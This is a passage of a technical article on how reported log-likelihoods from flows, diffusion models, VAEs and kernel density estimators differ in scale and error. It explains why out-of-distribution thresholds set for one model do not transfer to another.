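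The architecture can also cap the log-likelihood. Each coupling layer in RealNVP leaves about half of the features unchanged and shifts and rescales the rest. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors. Tumay and colleagues use six coupling layers and stabilise the scale factors with a hyperbolic tangent. If this keeps each logarithm between −1 and 1, six layers acting on alternate halves of 23 features can add at most 69 nats, and no input can have a log-likelihood above about 48 nats. Without such a limit, a flow could assign much higher densities to data close to a lower-dimensional surface.

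### Continuous-time flows: the solver

For a continuous-time flow with velocity field v(z, t), the simple distribution at time 0 and the data at time 1, the log-density is

log p(x) = log p₀(z(0)) − ∫₀¹ Tr(∂v/∂z) dt

The trace is the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries. It measures how fast the flow expands the space around the moving point.

Even with a perfect velocity field, the solver's finite steps can give the wrong number. Flow matching, a common way to train these models, pairs random noise with data and teaches the network the average velocity along straight lines between them. For the example data, the ideal velocity is

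v(z, t) = z · (2t − 1) / (t² + (1 − t)²)

The flow contracts the cloud of points until halfway and then expands it again. The two effects cancel, so exact integration gives the true log-density. Now use Euler's method, which divides the path into equal steps and holds the velocity constant during each one:

| Calculation | Average log-likelihood | Standard deviation | Score at S = 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
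| Exact | −32.64 | 3.39 | −67.1 |
| 100 Euler steps | −32.57 | 3.31 | −66.2 |
| 10 Euler steps | −32.32 | 2.62 | −59.0 |

The last column is for an unusual input, typical of what you'd get if every feature had twice its normal standard deviation. With ten steps, the average score is only 0.3 nats too high, but the score for the unusual input is 8 nats too high. Checking only the average NLL would miss most of the error, which is largest for the inputs a detector should catch.

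Simple solvers also overestimate likelihood in practice. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) compared several solvers on one model and found that Euler's method overestimated the likelihood, while the others all gave very similar values. With the midpoint method, which evaluates the velocity halfway through each step, the result stopped changing after about 60 steps. *FALCON* (2025) describes the overestimate as a known, systematic problem for solvers with a fixed step size. It instead uses an adaptive solver, which shortens its steps wherever the estimated error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

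An adaptive solver is reliable only if its tolerance is tight enough for the velocity field. Ng, Batzolis and Girolami (2026), in *Compatible Likelihoods for Flow Matching on Manifolds*, compared training objectives on a simple distribution on a circle, where every model's ideal behaviour can be calculated exactly. Solvers struggled with models trained on objectives that do not recover the correct average velocity, because the velocity in these models changes rapidly in space and time. The practical test is to tighten the tolerance until the scores of individual inputs, including unusual ones, stop changing.

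### Continuous-time flows: the trace

Computing the trace exactly takes about as much work as evaluating the network once per input dimension. Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *FFJORD*, avoided this cost with Hutchinson's estimator. It draws a random vector ε, called a probe, whose entries are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, and computes εᵀAε, where A is the Jacobian. Written out, this is

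εᵀAε = Σᵢ aᵢᵢ εᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ

On average, εᵢ² is 1 and εᵢεⱼ is 0 for i ≠ j, so the average estimate equals the trace. With any single probe, the off-diagonal entries add noise. Grathwohl and colleagues keep the same probe throughout each solve so that the solver integrates a smooth function. This does not bias the estimate, but the errors at successive times share the same random vector, so they don't average out as independent errors would.

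The distribution of the probe's entries also affects the noise. If every entry is +1 or −1, εᵢ² is always 1 and the diagonal contributes no noise. With Gaussian entries, εᵢ² varies, so the diagonal does contribute noise. Suppose each of the 23 features has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the flow only has to stretch the data tenfold. The trace integral is then 23 ln 10, or 53.0 nats. A probe with ±1 entries gives this value exactly, while a single Gaussian probe gives it only on average, with a standard deviation of 15.6 nats.

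Learned velocity fields have off-diagonal entries, so both kinds of probe are noisy. Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, measured the noise on a diffusion model of 26 measurement uncertainties in galaxy brightness. They scored the same test data with the exact trace and with several estimates:

| Method | Standard deviation of the error, in nats | Speed relative to the exact trace |
|---|---|---|
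| Hutchinson, 1 probe | 6.12 | 2.3 times |
| Hutchinson, 4 probes | 3.08 | 1.4 times |
| Hutchinson, 8 probes | 2.14 | 0.9 times |
| Hutch++, 4 probes | 2.98 | 0.1 times |

Noise of 6.12 nats would be larger than the entire spread of the example data. A threshold of τ = −41.95 rejects 1% of ID inputs when the scores are exact, and about 9% when independent noise of this size is added. With eight probes it rejects about 2%, but the eight-probe estimate took longer than the exact calculation. There is therefore little reason to use a random estimate when scoring inputs with a few dozen features.

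Hutch++, the last method in the table, computes the largest contributions to the trace directly and estimates only the remainder with random probes. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling*, argue that this should help most when a few directions dominate the Jacobian, which is common when data lie near a thin surface. For symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, their bound on the variance falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of probes, while Hutchinson's estimator gives only the inverse. Jagwani and colleagues saw almost no gain at four probes, and the extra matrix calculations made the method much slower than computing the exact trace.

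Random estimates of the trace become more useful as the exact trace takes more computation, but they can also become noisier. *Conditional neural control variates for variance reduction in Bayesian inverse problems* (2026) tested Hutchinson's estimator on a 100-dimensional vector field that was not a density model. The relative error was 66% with one probe and still 8% with 100.

Noise in the trace estimate matters more for thresholds than for training. Training errors cancel over many examples, but a threshold acts on one input at a time, and an unbiased estimate can still put that input on the wrong side. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the noise negligible in practice because stochastic gradient descent tolerates noisy gradients, an argument that is sound for training but doesn't extend to thresholds. Grathwohl and colleagues trained with the estimator but used the exact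 trace for all their test results except those on two image sets, where it took too much computation. For those two, they reported that the estimator added a variance of less than 0.0001 to the log-likelihood over the validation set. That can be reassuring about a benchmark average, but it doesn't establish how far a single image's score might move.

Using the same probe for every evaluation makes scores reproducible. The error remains, but for a given probe it depends only on the input, so a threshold set with one probe may not suit scores computed with another.

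### Diffusion models: three different numbers

A diffusion model mixes an input x with Gaussian noise ε to produce zₜ = αₜx + σₜε. In the common variance-preserving version, αₜ² + σₜ² = 1, and the noise variance σₜ² rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as t increases. A network learns to predict ε from zₜ. Its predictions can be used to compute a training loss, an ELBO or a log-likelihood based on a differential equation.

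The **training loss** is the average squared error of the predicted noise, ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t)‖². On the example data, if the noise variance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect network has a loss of

7.67 + S/6

The loss averages 11.5, with a standard deviation of 1.13. With its sign reversed, it ranks these inputs in the same order as the true density, so it could be used as a score with its own threshold. But it is not a log-likelihood, and its scale depends on the mix of noise levels.

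The **ELBO** adds up one term for each step of the reverse process. If z₁ is the least noisy version of x and z_T the noisiest, then

ELBO(x) = average of [ log p(x|z₁) − KL(q(z_T|x) ‖ p(z_T)) − Σ KL(q(zₛ|zₜ, x) ‖ p(zₛ|zₜ)) ]

Each term in the sum compares the model's prediction of a less noisy version zₛ with the prediction it would make if x were known. The middle term is usually tiny because the noisiest version retains almost nothing of x. Leaving out the first term, as some training code does, changes the total.

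The third number comes from the **probability-flow equation**, which turns the diffusion model into a continuous-time flow. For the example data, the ideal velocity is zero everywhere, because mixing a standard Gaussian with Gaussian noise in these proportions leaves the distribution unchanged. A perfect model therefore gives exactly −32.64. A real model has the same solver and trace errors as any continuous-time flow.

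Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, points out that the probability-flow equation gives the density of a deterministic process, which only approximates the density of the random process that the diffusion model normally uses to generate samples. The two densities agree when the network is perfect. Otherwise, the ELBO is a lower bound for the random process only and could even be higher than the probability-flow value, so the probability-flow value isn't simply a more accurate version of the ELBO.

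Different scores from one diffusion model can rank inputs about equally well. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features that an image classifier extracted from CIFAR-10, and used CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, as OOD data. The full probability-flow log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.869, and the log-density of the transformed point under the simple distribution, which leaves out the trace integral, had an AUROC of 0.885. Omitting the integral can still change the scale of the scores, so a threshold set for one score would not generally suit the other.

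Small choices in the probability-flow calculation can also change image scores by hundreds of nats. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* that the calculation becomes unstable near zero noise, so researchers start it at a small positive noise level. At that level, the model has learned images with a little Gaussian noise, but standard dequantisation adds uniform noise. They replaced the uniform noise with a truncated Gaussian that matches the training noise. With this change, the same diffusion model's result on CIFAR-10 improved from 2.78 to 2.64 bits per dimension, or by about 298 nats per image.

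Replacing the trace method had a smaller effect on the average. Jagwani and colleagues kept the same diffusion model and trained a second network to predict the trace. This removes the random noise but introduces a slight bias. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 3.403 to 3.428 bits per dimension, or by about 53 nats per image, while the standard deviation across images fell from about 1,240 nats to 940.

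### How skipped steps inflate the bound

A diffusion model's full ELBO can require about a thousand steps, which is slow if a system has to score every simulated action. Tumay and colleagues therefore sum the terms for only 20 to 50 selected steps. They attribute their diffusion model's very high NLL to this shortened bound.

The calculation is still a valid lower bound if each term describes the full jump between selected noise levels, but the bound can become extremely loose. Many diffusion models fix the variance of p(zₛ|zₜ) at the posterior variance, which is the variance zₛ would have if x were known. This is nearly correct over a short step but far too small over a long jump, where uncertainty about x matters much more.

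In the example, consider a jump from a noise variance of 0.01 down to 0.0001. The true reverse distribution has a variance of 0.0099 in each dimension, while the small posterior variance is 0.000099. The ratio r is 100, the same as the ratio of the two noise levels. Even if the network predicts the mean perfectly, the bound loses the divergence between these two Gaussians, which the formula from the VAE example gives:

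(100 − 1 − ln 100)/2 = 47.2 nats per dimension

In 23 dimensions, the total is about 1,086 nats. Dividing the jump into steps with equal ratios removes nearly all of the loss:

| Steps from 0.01 to 0.0001 | Ratio r per step | Total loss in 23 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,086 nats |
| 2 | 10 | 154 nats |
| 10 | 1.58 | 14.3 nats |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.2 nats |

If the rest of the calculation is exact, the single jump lowers the average score from −32.64 to about −1,118. It also raises the standard deviation from 3.39 to 6.7, so shifting τ by 1,086 nats would not restore the original decisions. Estimating the term with a single random noise vector gives the score of one fixed input a standard deviation of about 336 nats, roughly 100 times the true standard deviation across inputs.

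Skipped steps alone seem unlikely to account for the walker model's NLL of 750,839. In the usual linear schedule, the noise variance runs from 0.0001 to almost 1. On the example data, a single jump across that range would add about 115,000 nats to the bound, and dividing the range into 20 or 50 steps would add less. However, the walker data are not Gaussian, and a real network makes errors in predicting the mean. The bound divides the square of each error by the same small variance, so modest errors could account for the rest.

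Using the correct variance for each jump would eliminate the loss in the example. But real data can have reverse distributions that are far from Gaussian over long jumps, and then no choice of variance would eliminate the loss completely.

### Swapping the thresholds

Suppose an engineer sets τ at each model's 1st percentile, the score below which 1% of ID inputs fall. For the models above, the thresholds are:

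| Model | Average | Standard deviation | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flow | −32.64 | 3.39 | −41.95 |
| Kernel density estimator, bandwidth 1 | −34.86 | 1.70 | −39.52 |
| The same estimator without its constant | −13.72 | 1.70 | −18.38 |
| Linear VAE, decoder variance 0.1 | −56.08 | 18.92 | −113.7 |
| Diffusion ELBO with one long jump | −1,118 | 6.7 | −1,137 |

The exact flow and the kernel density estimator that lacks its constant both give scores that fall steadily as S grows, so they rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC against any OOD data. With its own threshold, each model rejects exactly the inputs with S above 41.6. This rejects about 99% of OOD data with twice the normal standard deviation in every feature.

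If the engineer applies the flow's threshold of −41.95 to the kernel density estimator, the rule rejects an input only when S is above 136. This happens with probability about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ for an ID input, and for only about 6.5% of the OOD data. If the engineer instead applies the estimator's threshold of −18.38 to the flow, the rule rejects every input, because the flow never scores above −21.14. Even at the centre of the data, the flow's score is 2.8 nats below the threshold, so the reward penalty would be almost saturated.

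Correcting only the offset isn't enough. The flow's threshold is 9.3 nats below its average, and the same margin puts the kernel density estimator's threshold at −23.04. Because the estimator's scores have half the spread, this threshold rejects only about 1 in 30,000 ID inputs instead of 1 in 100, and misses about 11% of the OOD data instead of 1%.

The VAE also ranks inputs in a different order, because it gives too much weight to the seven features that its latent code leaves out. Applied to the VAE's scores, the flow's threshold would reject about three quarters of ID inputs. Resetting τ to the VAE's own 1st percentile would restore the 1% rejection rate, as it would for any score, but would not correct the ranking.

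### Sources of error by family

The table shows the direction of each reported number's error relative to the fitted model's own log-density. If the model fits the data badly, that log-density can also differ from the data's true log-density by any amount.

| Reported number | Status | Direction of error | Settings that change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | Exact if complete | Missing constant: too high or too low, depending on bandwidth | Bandwidth, constant, number of neighbours, divisor |
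| VAE, ELBO | Lower bound | Too low on average | Decoder variance, encoder accuracy |
| VAE, importance-weighted bound | Lower bound, tighter with more codes | Too low on average | Decoder variance, encoder accuracy, number of codes |
| Normalising flow | Exact | Rounding only | Architecture, limits on scale factors |
| Continuous-time flow | Approximate | Either way; Euler's method often too high on average | Solver, step size or tolerance, trace method, probes |
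| Diffusion, training loss | Not a log-likelihood | Not applicable | Noise schedule, weighting of noise levels |
| Diffusion, ELBO | Lower bound | Too low on average, severely so after long jumps | Number of steps, reverse variance, noise draws, omitted terms |
| Diffusion, probability-flow value | Approximate | Either way | Solver, trace method, starting noise level, dequantisation |

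## Experiments that score the same data with several models

The standard Gaussian in the previous section has a known density, so a short calculation gives the error in every reported number. Nobody knows the true density of photographs or weather maps, but experiments on such data can still check whether a reported log-likelihood matches the model's own density, and whether several models rank the same inputs in the same order.

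### Likelihoods estimated from generated samples

In the mid-2010s, researchers often compared image generators using log-likelihoods computed by a different model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random codes into images but does not assign a density to an image. Researchers therefore drew samples from the generator, often 10,000, fitted a kernel density estimator to them and used it to score test images. They called the result a Parzen-window estimate.

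Theis and colleagues collected such estimates for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Seven published models scored between 121 and 282 nats, and real training images scored 243 when used in place of generated ones. The researchers then grouped the training images into 10,000 clusters and treated the cluster averages as a generator's output. These averages scored 313 nats, higher than the real images, even though a generator that can produce only 10,000 fixed images has a true log-likelihood of minus infinity on new ones. The averages probably did well because the estimate depends only on distances, and a cluster average tends to be closer to a new image than another real image is.

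Drawing more samples does little to improve the estimate. Theis and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to patches of just 6 by 6 pixels, where the exact log-likelihood is available, and no feasible number of samples brought the estimate close to it.

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, used a much more accurate estimate. They trained VAEs, GANs and generative moment matching networks (GMMNs), which learn to reproduce summary statistics of the data. They trained one model of each type with 10 code dimensions and one with 50. All six models had Gaussian output noise of a fixed variance, because a GAN or GMMN has no density without it.

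The density of an image x is then the average of p(x|z) over all codes z. Almost every code contributes nothing and a few contribute nearly everything, so an average over random codes usually misses most of the total. Annealed importance sampling approaches the important codes gradually, using the functions

f(z) = p(z) · p(x|z)^β

where β rises from 0 to 1 in thousands of small steps. At β = 0 the codes follow the prior, and at β = 1 they concentrate where they could have produced x. After each increase in β, the algorithm multiplies a running weight by the ratio of the new f to the old f at the current code, then moves the code at random in a way that suits the new f. The final weights average to the correct density. The logarithm of the estimate is a lower bound on average, and the chance that it overshoots by more than b nats is below e^(−b).

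Running the steps in reverse gives an upper bound. The reverse run must start from a code that really did produce the image, so it works only on images from the model itself. On such images, the two bounds were within 1.6 nats of each other for five of the models and about 10 nats apart for the larger GAN. On real test images, the average log-likelihoods in nats were:

| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Importance-weighted bound | Kernel density estimate |
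|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 code dimensions | 991 | 826 | 351 |
| VAE, 10 | 705 | 486 | 409 |
| GAN, 50 | 627 | – | 300 |
| GMMN, 50 | 593 | – | 277 |
| GMMN, 10 | 347 | – | 263 |
| GAN, 10 | 329 | – | 260 |

All three methods give lower bounds, so the highest number in each row is the most accurate. The kernel density estimate reduces a range of 663 nats to 149 and ranks the two VAEs in the wrong order. The importance-weighted bound ranks them correctly, but even with 200,000 codes per image it is 165 nats too low for one and 219 nats too low for the other. On training images, Wu and colleagues estimated a smaller shortfall, of at least about 33 nats, which suggests that the encoder had overfitted.

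The choice of decoder changed the scores by more than any of these gaps. A VAE with a learned output variance scored at least 2,200 nats on the same data. One reason for the high score is that pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always close to zero, so a model can give them a very narrow, very high density.

### Evaluation choices in diffusion models

Besides the diffusion model whose score rose by about 298 nats per image with truncated Gaussian noise, Zheng and colleagues trained two better ones and evaluated all three with both kinds of dequantisation noise. The results on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension, show how much of a published improvement can come from the evaluation:

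| Model | Uniform noise | Truncated Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier diffusion model, retrained | 2.78 | 2.64 |
| New training method | 2.75 | 2.61 |
| New training method with fine-tuning | 2.74 | 2.60 |

Together, the improvements in training lower the score by 0.04 bits per dimension, about 85 nats. Changing the noise shifts it by 0.14 in every row. The three models rank in the same order in each column, but a reader who compared 2.74 from one paper with 2.64 from another would pick the worse model.

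Zheng and colleagues use the same idea to set the starting noise level. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, each whole-number pixel value has an interval that extends 1/256 to either side. They choose the starting time so that three standard deviations of the model's noise equal that distance, which makes the ratio σ/α equal to 1/768. Truncation then removes very little of the Gaussian, so the evaluation inputs closely resemble the slightly noisy images that the model learned. An earlier diffusion model had learned the same noise level during training.

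They also tried an importance-weighted estimate, which averages the density over 20 noise draws before taking the logarithm. This improved the fine-tuned model's result from 2.60 to 2.57, or by another 64 nats.

These figures are averages over a test set, so they don't show whether every image's score shifts by the same amount. Either way, an engineer who updates only the evaluation code still has to set τ again.

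### A good average and a single extreme event

*Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests how much one can learn from the log-likelihood of a single input. It uses cBottle, a diffusion model that generates states of the global atmosphere for a given date and map of sea temperatures.

They point out that a good average NLL says nothing about the accuracy of log p(x) for one particular x. They therefore derive a bound on the size of the error from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model:

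average of |log p_true(x) − log p_model(x)| ≤ KL + √(2 · KL)

If the divergence is 2 nats, the average error is at most 4 nats, but one input in a thousand could still be wrong by nearly 4,000 nats if the others were almost exact. This bound covers only inputs from the data distribution, so it gives no guarantee for OOD inputs. For real data, the divergence is also unknown.

Manshausen and colleagues then scored a real extreme, the Antarctic heatwave of March 2022, when temperatures reached 39 °C above normal for the season. By one measure, it was the largest heatwave on record. They trained a smaller diffusion model on surface temperatures south of 65° S from cBottle's output, and used it to score historical weather records. The heatwave's log-likelihood was ordinary for the time of year, and more extreme regional temperatures did not have lower scores on average. The season mattered much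 more, with higher scores in summer than in winter. Manshausen and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and its result as largely negative.

Even a perfect model might have missed the heatwave. In a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian, moving an input five standard deviations along one direction lowers its log-density by 12.5 nats. That drop is small compared with the variation among ordinary inputs, whose log-densities have a standard deviation of about 39 nats because each one sums contributions from every direction. The same kind of variation could hide a heatwave that is extreme mainly in its regional average.

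Their more successful experiment used a ratio of two densities. They steered cBottle towards producing tropical cyclones near Miami, then calculated how likely each sample was without steering compared with its likelihood under steering. Weighting each steered sample by this ratio should recover how often the unsteered model produces a cyclone there. With 704 samples per setting, they obtained:

| Steering | Average log-ratio | Standard deviation | Estimated cyclone frequency |
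|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct count | – | – | 0.017 |
| A narrow range of noise levels | −2.18 | 2.96 | 0.020 |
| All noise levels | −14.0 | 131 | 1.33 |
| All noise levels, weaker steering | −100 | 203 | 0.00097 |

A frequency above 1 is impossible. In each of the last two settings, a single sample dominated the weighted sum. With narrow steering, averaging the ratio over hundreds of samples works well, and a larger run of about 4,700 samples also agreed with direct counting to within two standard errors. But the ratios still varied a good deal between similar samples, and a threshold on one sample can't average out that variation.

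### The same reversal in three model families

Even an accurate log-likelihood can be higher for out-of-distribution inputs than for inputs like the training data. In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a VAE and PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, and all three gave higher likelihoods to SVHN images. When trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, all three also scored MNIST digits above the clothing. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not remove the reversal.

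"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" examined why Glow, a flow trained on CIFAR-10, gives SVHN images higher log-likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-density under a simple distribution and a volume correction, so the paper compared the datasets on each term. SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the first term, as it should, but much higher on the second, which suggested that the volume correction was the cause. However, SVHN still received higher log-likelihoods from a version of Glow that had the same volume correction for every input.

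For this version, they explain the result with an approximation. If the two datasets have about the same mean, then

average log p on OOD data − average log p on ID data ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p near the mean, and each Σ is a covariance matrix. Near a peak, log p curves downwards in every direction, so data that vary less around the mean score higher. SVHN has nearly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance. The approximation is crude, but for this restricted Glow it predicts that SVHN will score higher than CIFAR-10 whatever parameters the model has learned.

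The three families agree about SVHN but not about everything. Xiao, Yan and Amit, in *Likelihood Regret*, trained all three on the same data and scored four kinds of image, including random noise and images with a single constant value. The averages are in bits per dimension, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood:

| Trained on | Scored on | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
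| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant images | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant images | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |

After training on CIFAR-10, all three models rank the four kinds of image in the same order, but the distances between them differ. The VAE and Glow averages on CIFAR-10 differ by only 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 149 nats per image. That gap alone is not enough to decide how far to shift τ between the two models, because noise lies 1.86 bits per dimension above CIFAR-10 for the VAE and 5.33 above it for Glow, a difference of about 7,400 nats per image.

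For the VAE and Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, scores differ by at most 0.08 bits per dimension on clothing, digits and noise, but by 2.86 on constant images. On average, the VAE gives constant images a lower likelihood than clothing, while Glow gives them the highest likelihood of all, so shifting or rescaling the scores cannot turn one order into the other.

A model's family does not reliably predict its scores, because two models from the same family can differ more than models from different families. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, about 1,250 nats per image better than the Glow in this table.

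### Corrections that fail on another model

Reversed rankings often involve simple images, so some researchers correct the likelihood for complexity. They compress the image with a format such as PNG and subtract the file size from the model's NLL, both in bits. A high result indicates an OOD input. The correction removes the advantage of a constant image, because its compressed file is very small and little is subtracted from its NLL.

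Published tests of the PNG correction had shown good results with Glow and PixelCNN, but not with VAEs. Xiao and colleagues applied it to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.912 against SVHN, up from 0.193 for the plain likelihood. Against random noise, however, the AUROC fell from 1 to 0.032. Noise hardly compresses, so the correction subtracts many bits from its score. Glow and PixelCNN assign noise such a low likelihood that enough of the gap between noise and CIFAR-10 images usually remains after the correction. The VAE's gap is only 1.86 bits per dimension, so the correction more than cancels it.

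Another correction divides the likelihood by that of a background model trained on randomly altered images. It also did poorly on the CIFAR-10 VAE, with an AUROC of 0.265 against SVHN. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's low-dimensional latent code smooths away the pixel-level detail that the ratio depends on.

The paper also proposes its own score for VAEs, "likelihood regret", which measures how much the ELBO rises when the encoder is adjusted for a single input. The rise should be small for familiar images, which the encoder already handles well, and larger for unfamiliar ones. Likelihood regret had an AUROC of 0.875 against SVHN and 0.994 against noise, but only 0.691 against LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes. It doesn't transfer directly to a flow or PixelCNN, which have no encoder to adjust.

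### Entropy and the reversed ranking

An exact identity explains why the reversal can occur even when the model is perfect. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take it from a 2022 paper by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For ID data P, OOD data Q and a model p,

average log p on P − average log p on Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy. Likelihood ranks the two averages correctly when the left side is positive. If the OOD data have much lower entropy than the ID data, the entropy terms can make it negative, even when the model fits P exactly and KL(P‖p) is zero.

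A perfect model of a standard Gaussian scores OOD data with the same mean but half the standard deviation 0.375 nats per dimension higher, on average, than ID data. The OOD data's entropy is 0.693 nats per dimension lower, which raises their average score, and KL(Q‖p) is 0.318 nats per dimension, which lowers it. The approximation from Nalisnick and colleagues also gives 0.375, because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic. In 3,072 dimensions the gap is 1,152 nats, about 29 times the standard deviation of the ID scores.

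Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images only, then scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than three of the 256 brightness steps, was enough to reverse the ranking of the two datasets and raise AUROC to nearly 1.

Kim and Yoon also trained ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks, on several image sets. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.026 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, and 0.997 with the roles swapped. The result for the clothing and digit images was less expected. ResFlow ranked them mostly correctly, with an AUROC of 0.880, while Xiao and colleagues' VAE had 0.201. The architecture may not be the reason for this difference, because Kim and Yoon enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the single grey channel three times,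 and a change of representation like this can alter a ranking.

A detector based on the entropy argument adds noise to every input before the flow scores it. It adds more noise to inputs that are less similar to the in-distribution images in a pretrained classifier's feature space. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this raises AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. But the similarity measure alone has an AUROC of 0.995, and the detector reaches 0.994 when the flow receives only the noise, without the image. In this test, the flow's score therefore mostly reflects the noise level set by the similarity measure.

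Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat the similarity measure. In a further test, they used random similarity values that had an AUROC of only about 0.75. Their detector then reached 0.78 to 0.82 on three pairs with SVHN as the ID data, which they present as evidence that the flow adds information. However, the flow's likelihood alone had already reached at least 0.995 on these pairs, so the added noise made a good detector worse.

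The reversal seems to be much less common in tabular data. A companion paper by Kim, Phee and Yoon applies the entropy argument to such data, and its title says the phenomenon "rarely appears" there. Having fewer dimensions makes a reversal milder, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the Gaussian example, the AUROC is 0.30 with one feature, 0.08 with five and below 0.001 with 23, the number in the walker data. Another reason is probably the kind of anomaly people look for in tables. A faulty sensor or an unusual payment tends to produce values that are more spread out than normal, which raises the entropy of the OOD data. A sensor stuck near its average value would lower it.

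### Scoring features instead of pixels

Many recent detectors apply a density model to features from an image classifier or another pretrained network. Ding and colleagues trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on features from a ResNet-18 classifier. SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10 under the pixel model and lower under the feature model. Both were diffusion models, so switching from pixels to features was enough to correct the ranking.

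They then tested features from several networks, with the photograph collection ImageNet-1K as ID data and four other image sets as OOD data. They compared the diffusion model's likelihood with two methods that use no density model. One measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and the other measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. The average AUROCs were:

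| Network that supplies the features | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, trained without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| ViT, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| BiT, convolutional, trained with labels | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 |

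Changing the scoring method moves the AUROC by at most 0.035 in any row, while changing the features moves it by as much as 0.31. Changing the features can also bring back the reversed ranking. Against iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, the diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.993 on DINOv2 features but 0.414 on MAE features, which is below the 0.5 expected by chance. Even with the ViT features, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted about 23% of OOD images.

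For DINOv2, Ding and colleagues also varied the diffusion model's depth, learning rate and training time. Models that fitted the ID features better tended to detect OOD images better. However, the two-Gaussian example in the theory section shows that a better fit does not always improve detection.

Järve and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of density models, because they hold the features fixed and change only the estimator. All their features come from ResNet-18 classifiers. They compared the diffusion model's full log-likelihood with its prior term alone, which leaves out the trace integral. They also fitted a single Gaussian with independent features, a mixture of Gaussians and a kernel density estimator. These are some of the average AUROCs, with the OOD sets divided into ones similar to the ID data and ones clearly different from it:

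| Score | CIFAR-10, similar OOD | CIFAR-10, different OOD | ImageNet-200, similar OOD | ImageNet-200, different OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, full log-likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Diffusion, prior term only | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Kernel density estimator | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.508 |

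AUROC ignores offset and spread, so these differences come only from how each model ranks the inputs. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model is far ahead. On ImageNet-200, a single Gaussian that takes less than a minute to fit beats a diffusion model that took almost 19 hours to train. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes, or that they hadn't trained it well enough.

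The same diffusion network did much better on ImageNet-200 with another score, which compares how well the network predicts noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's five top-ranked classes for the image. This score had AUROCs of 0.809 and 0.857, so the network contained useful information that its log-likelihood did not reflect. However, the score also relies on the classifier's predictions, which a plain density model does not use.

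The ranking can also change during training. In one run, after 59 of 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the prior term had begun to separate ID from OOD data, but the full log-likelihood had not. By the end of training, both separated them. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the test images' scores also moved away from the training images' scores, probably because of overfitting. A threshold set on the training scores would then have been wrong for new ID images, even though the model had not been replaced by another.

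### What a new threshold can repair

Suppose two models score the same inputs. If their scores differ by a constant, moving τ by that constant is enough, as after a change of units. If the second model's scores are some other increasing function of the first model's scores, a suitable τ still restores every decision, but a graded penalty needs rescaling too, because a nat no longer means the same thing. If two inputs change places, no threshold on the second model can reproduce every decision that a threshold on the first could make. The experiments contain examples of all three:

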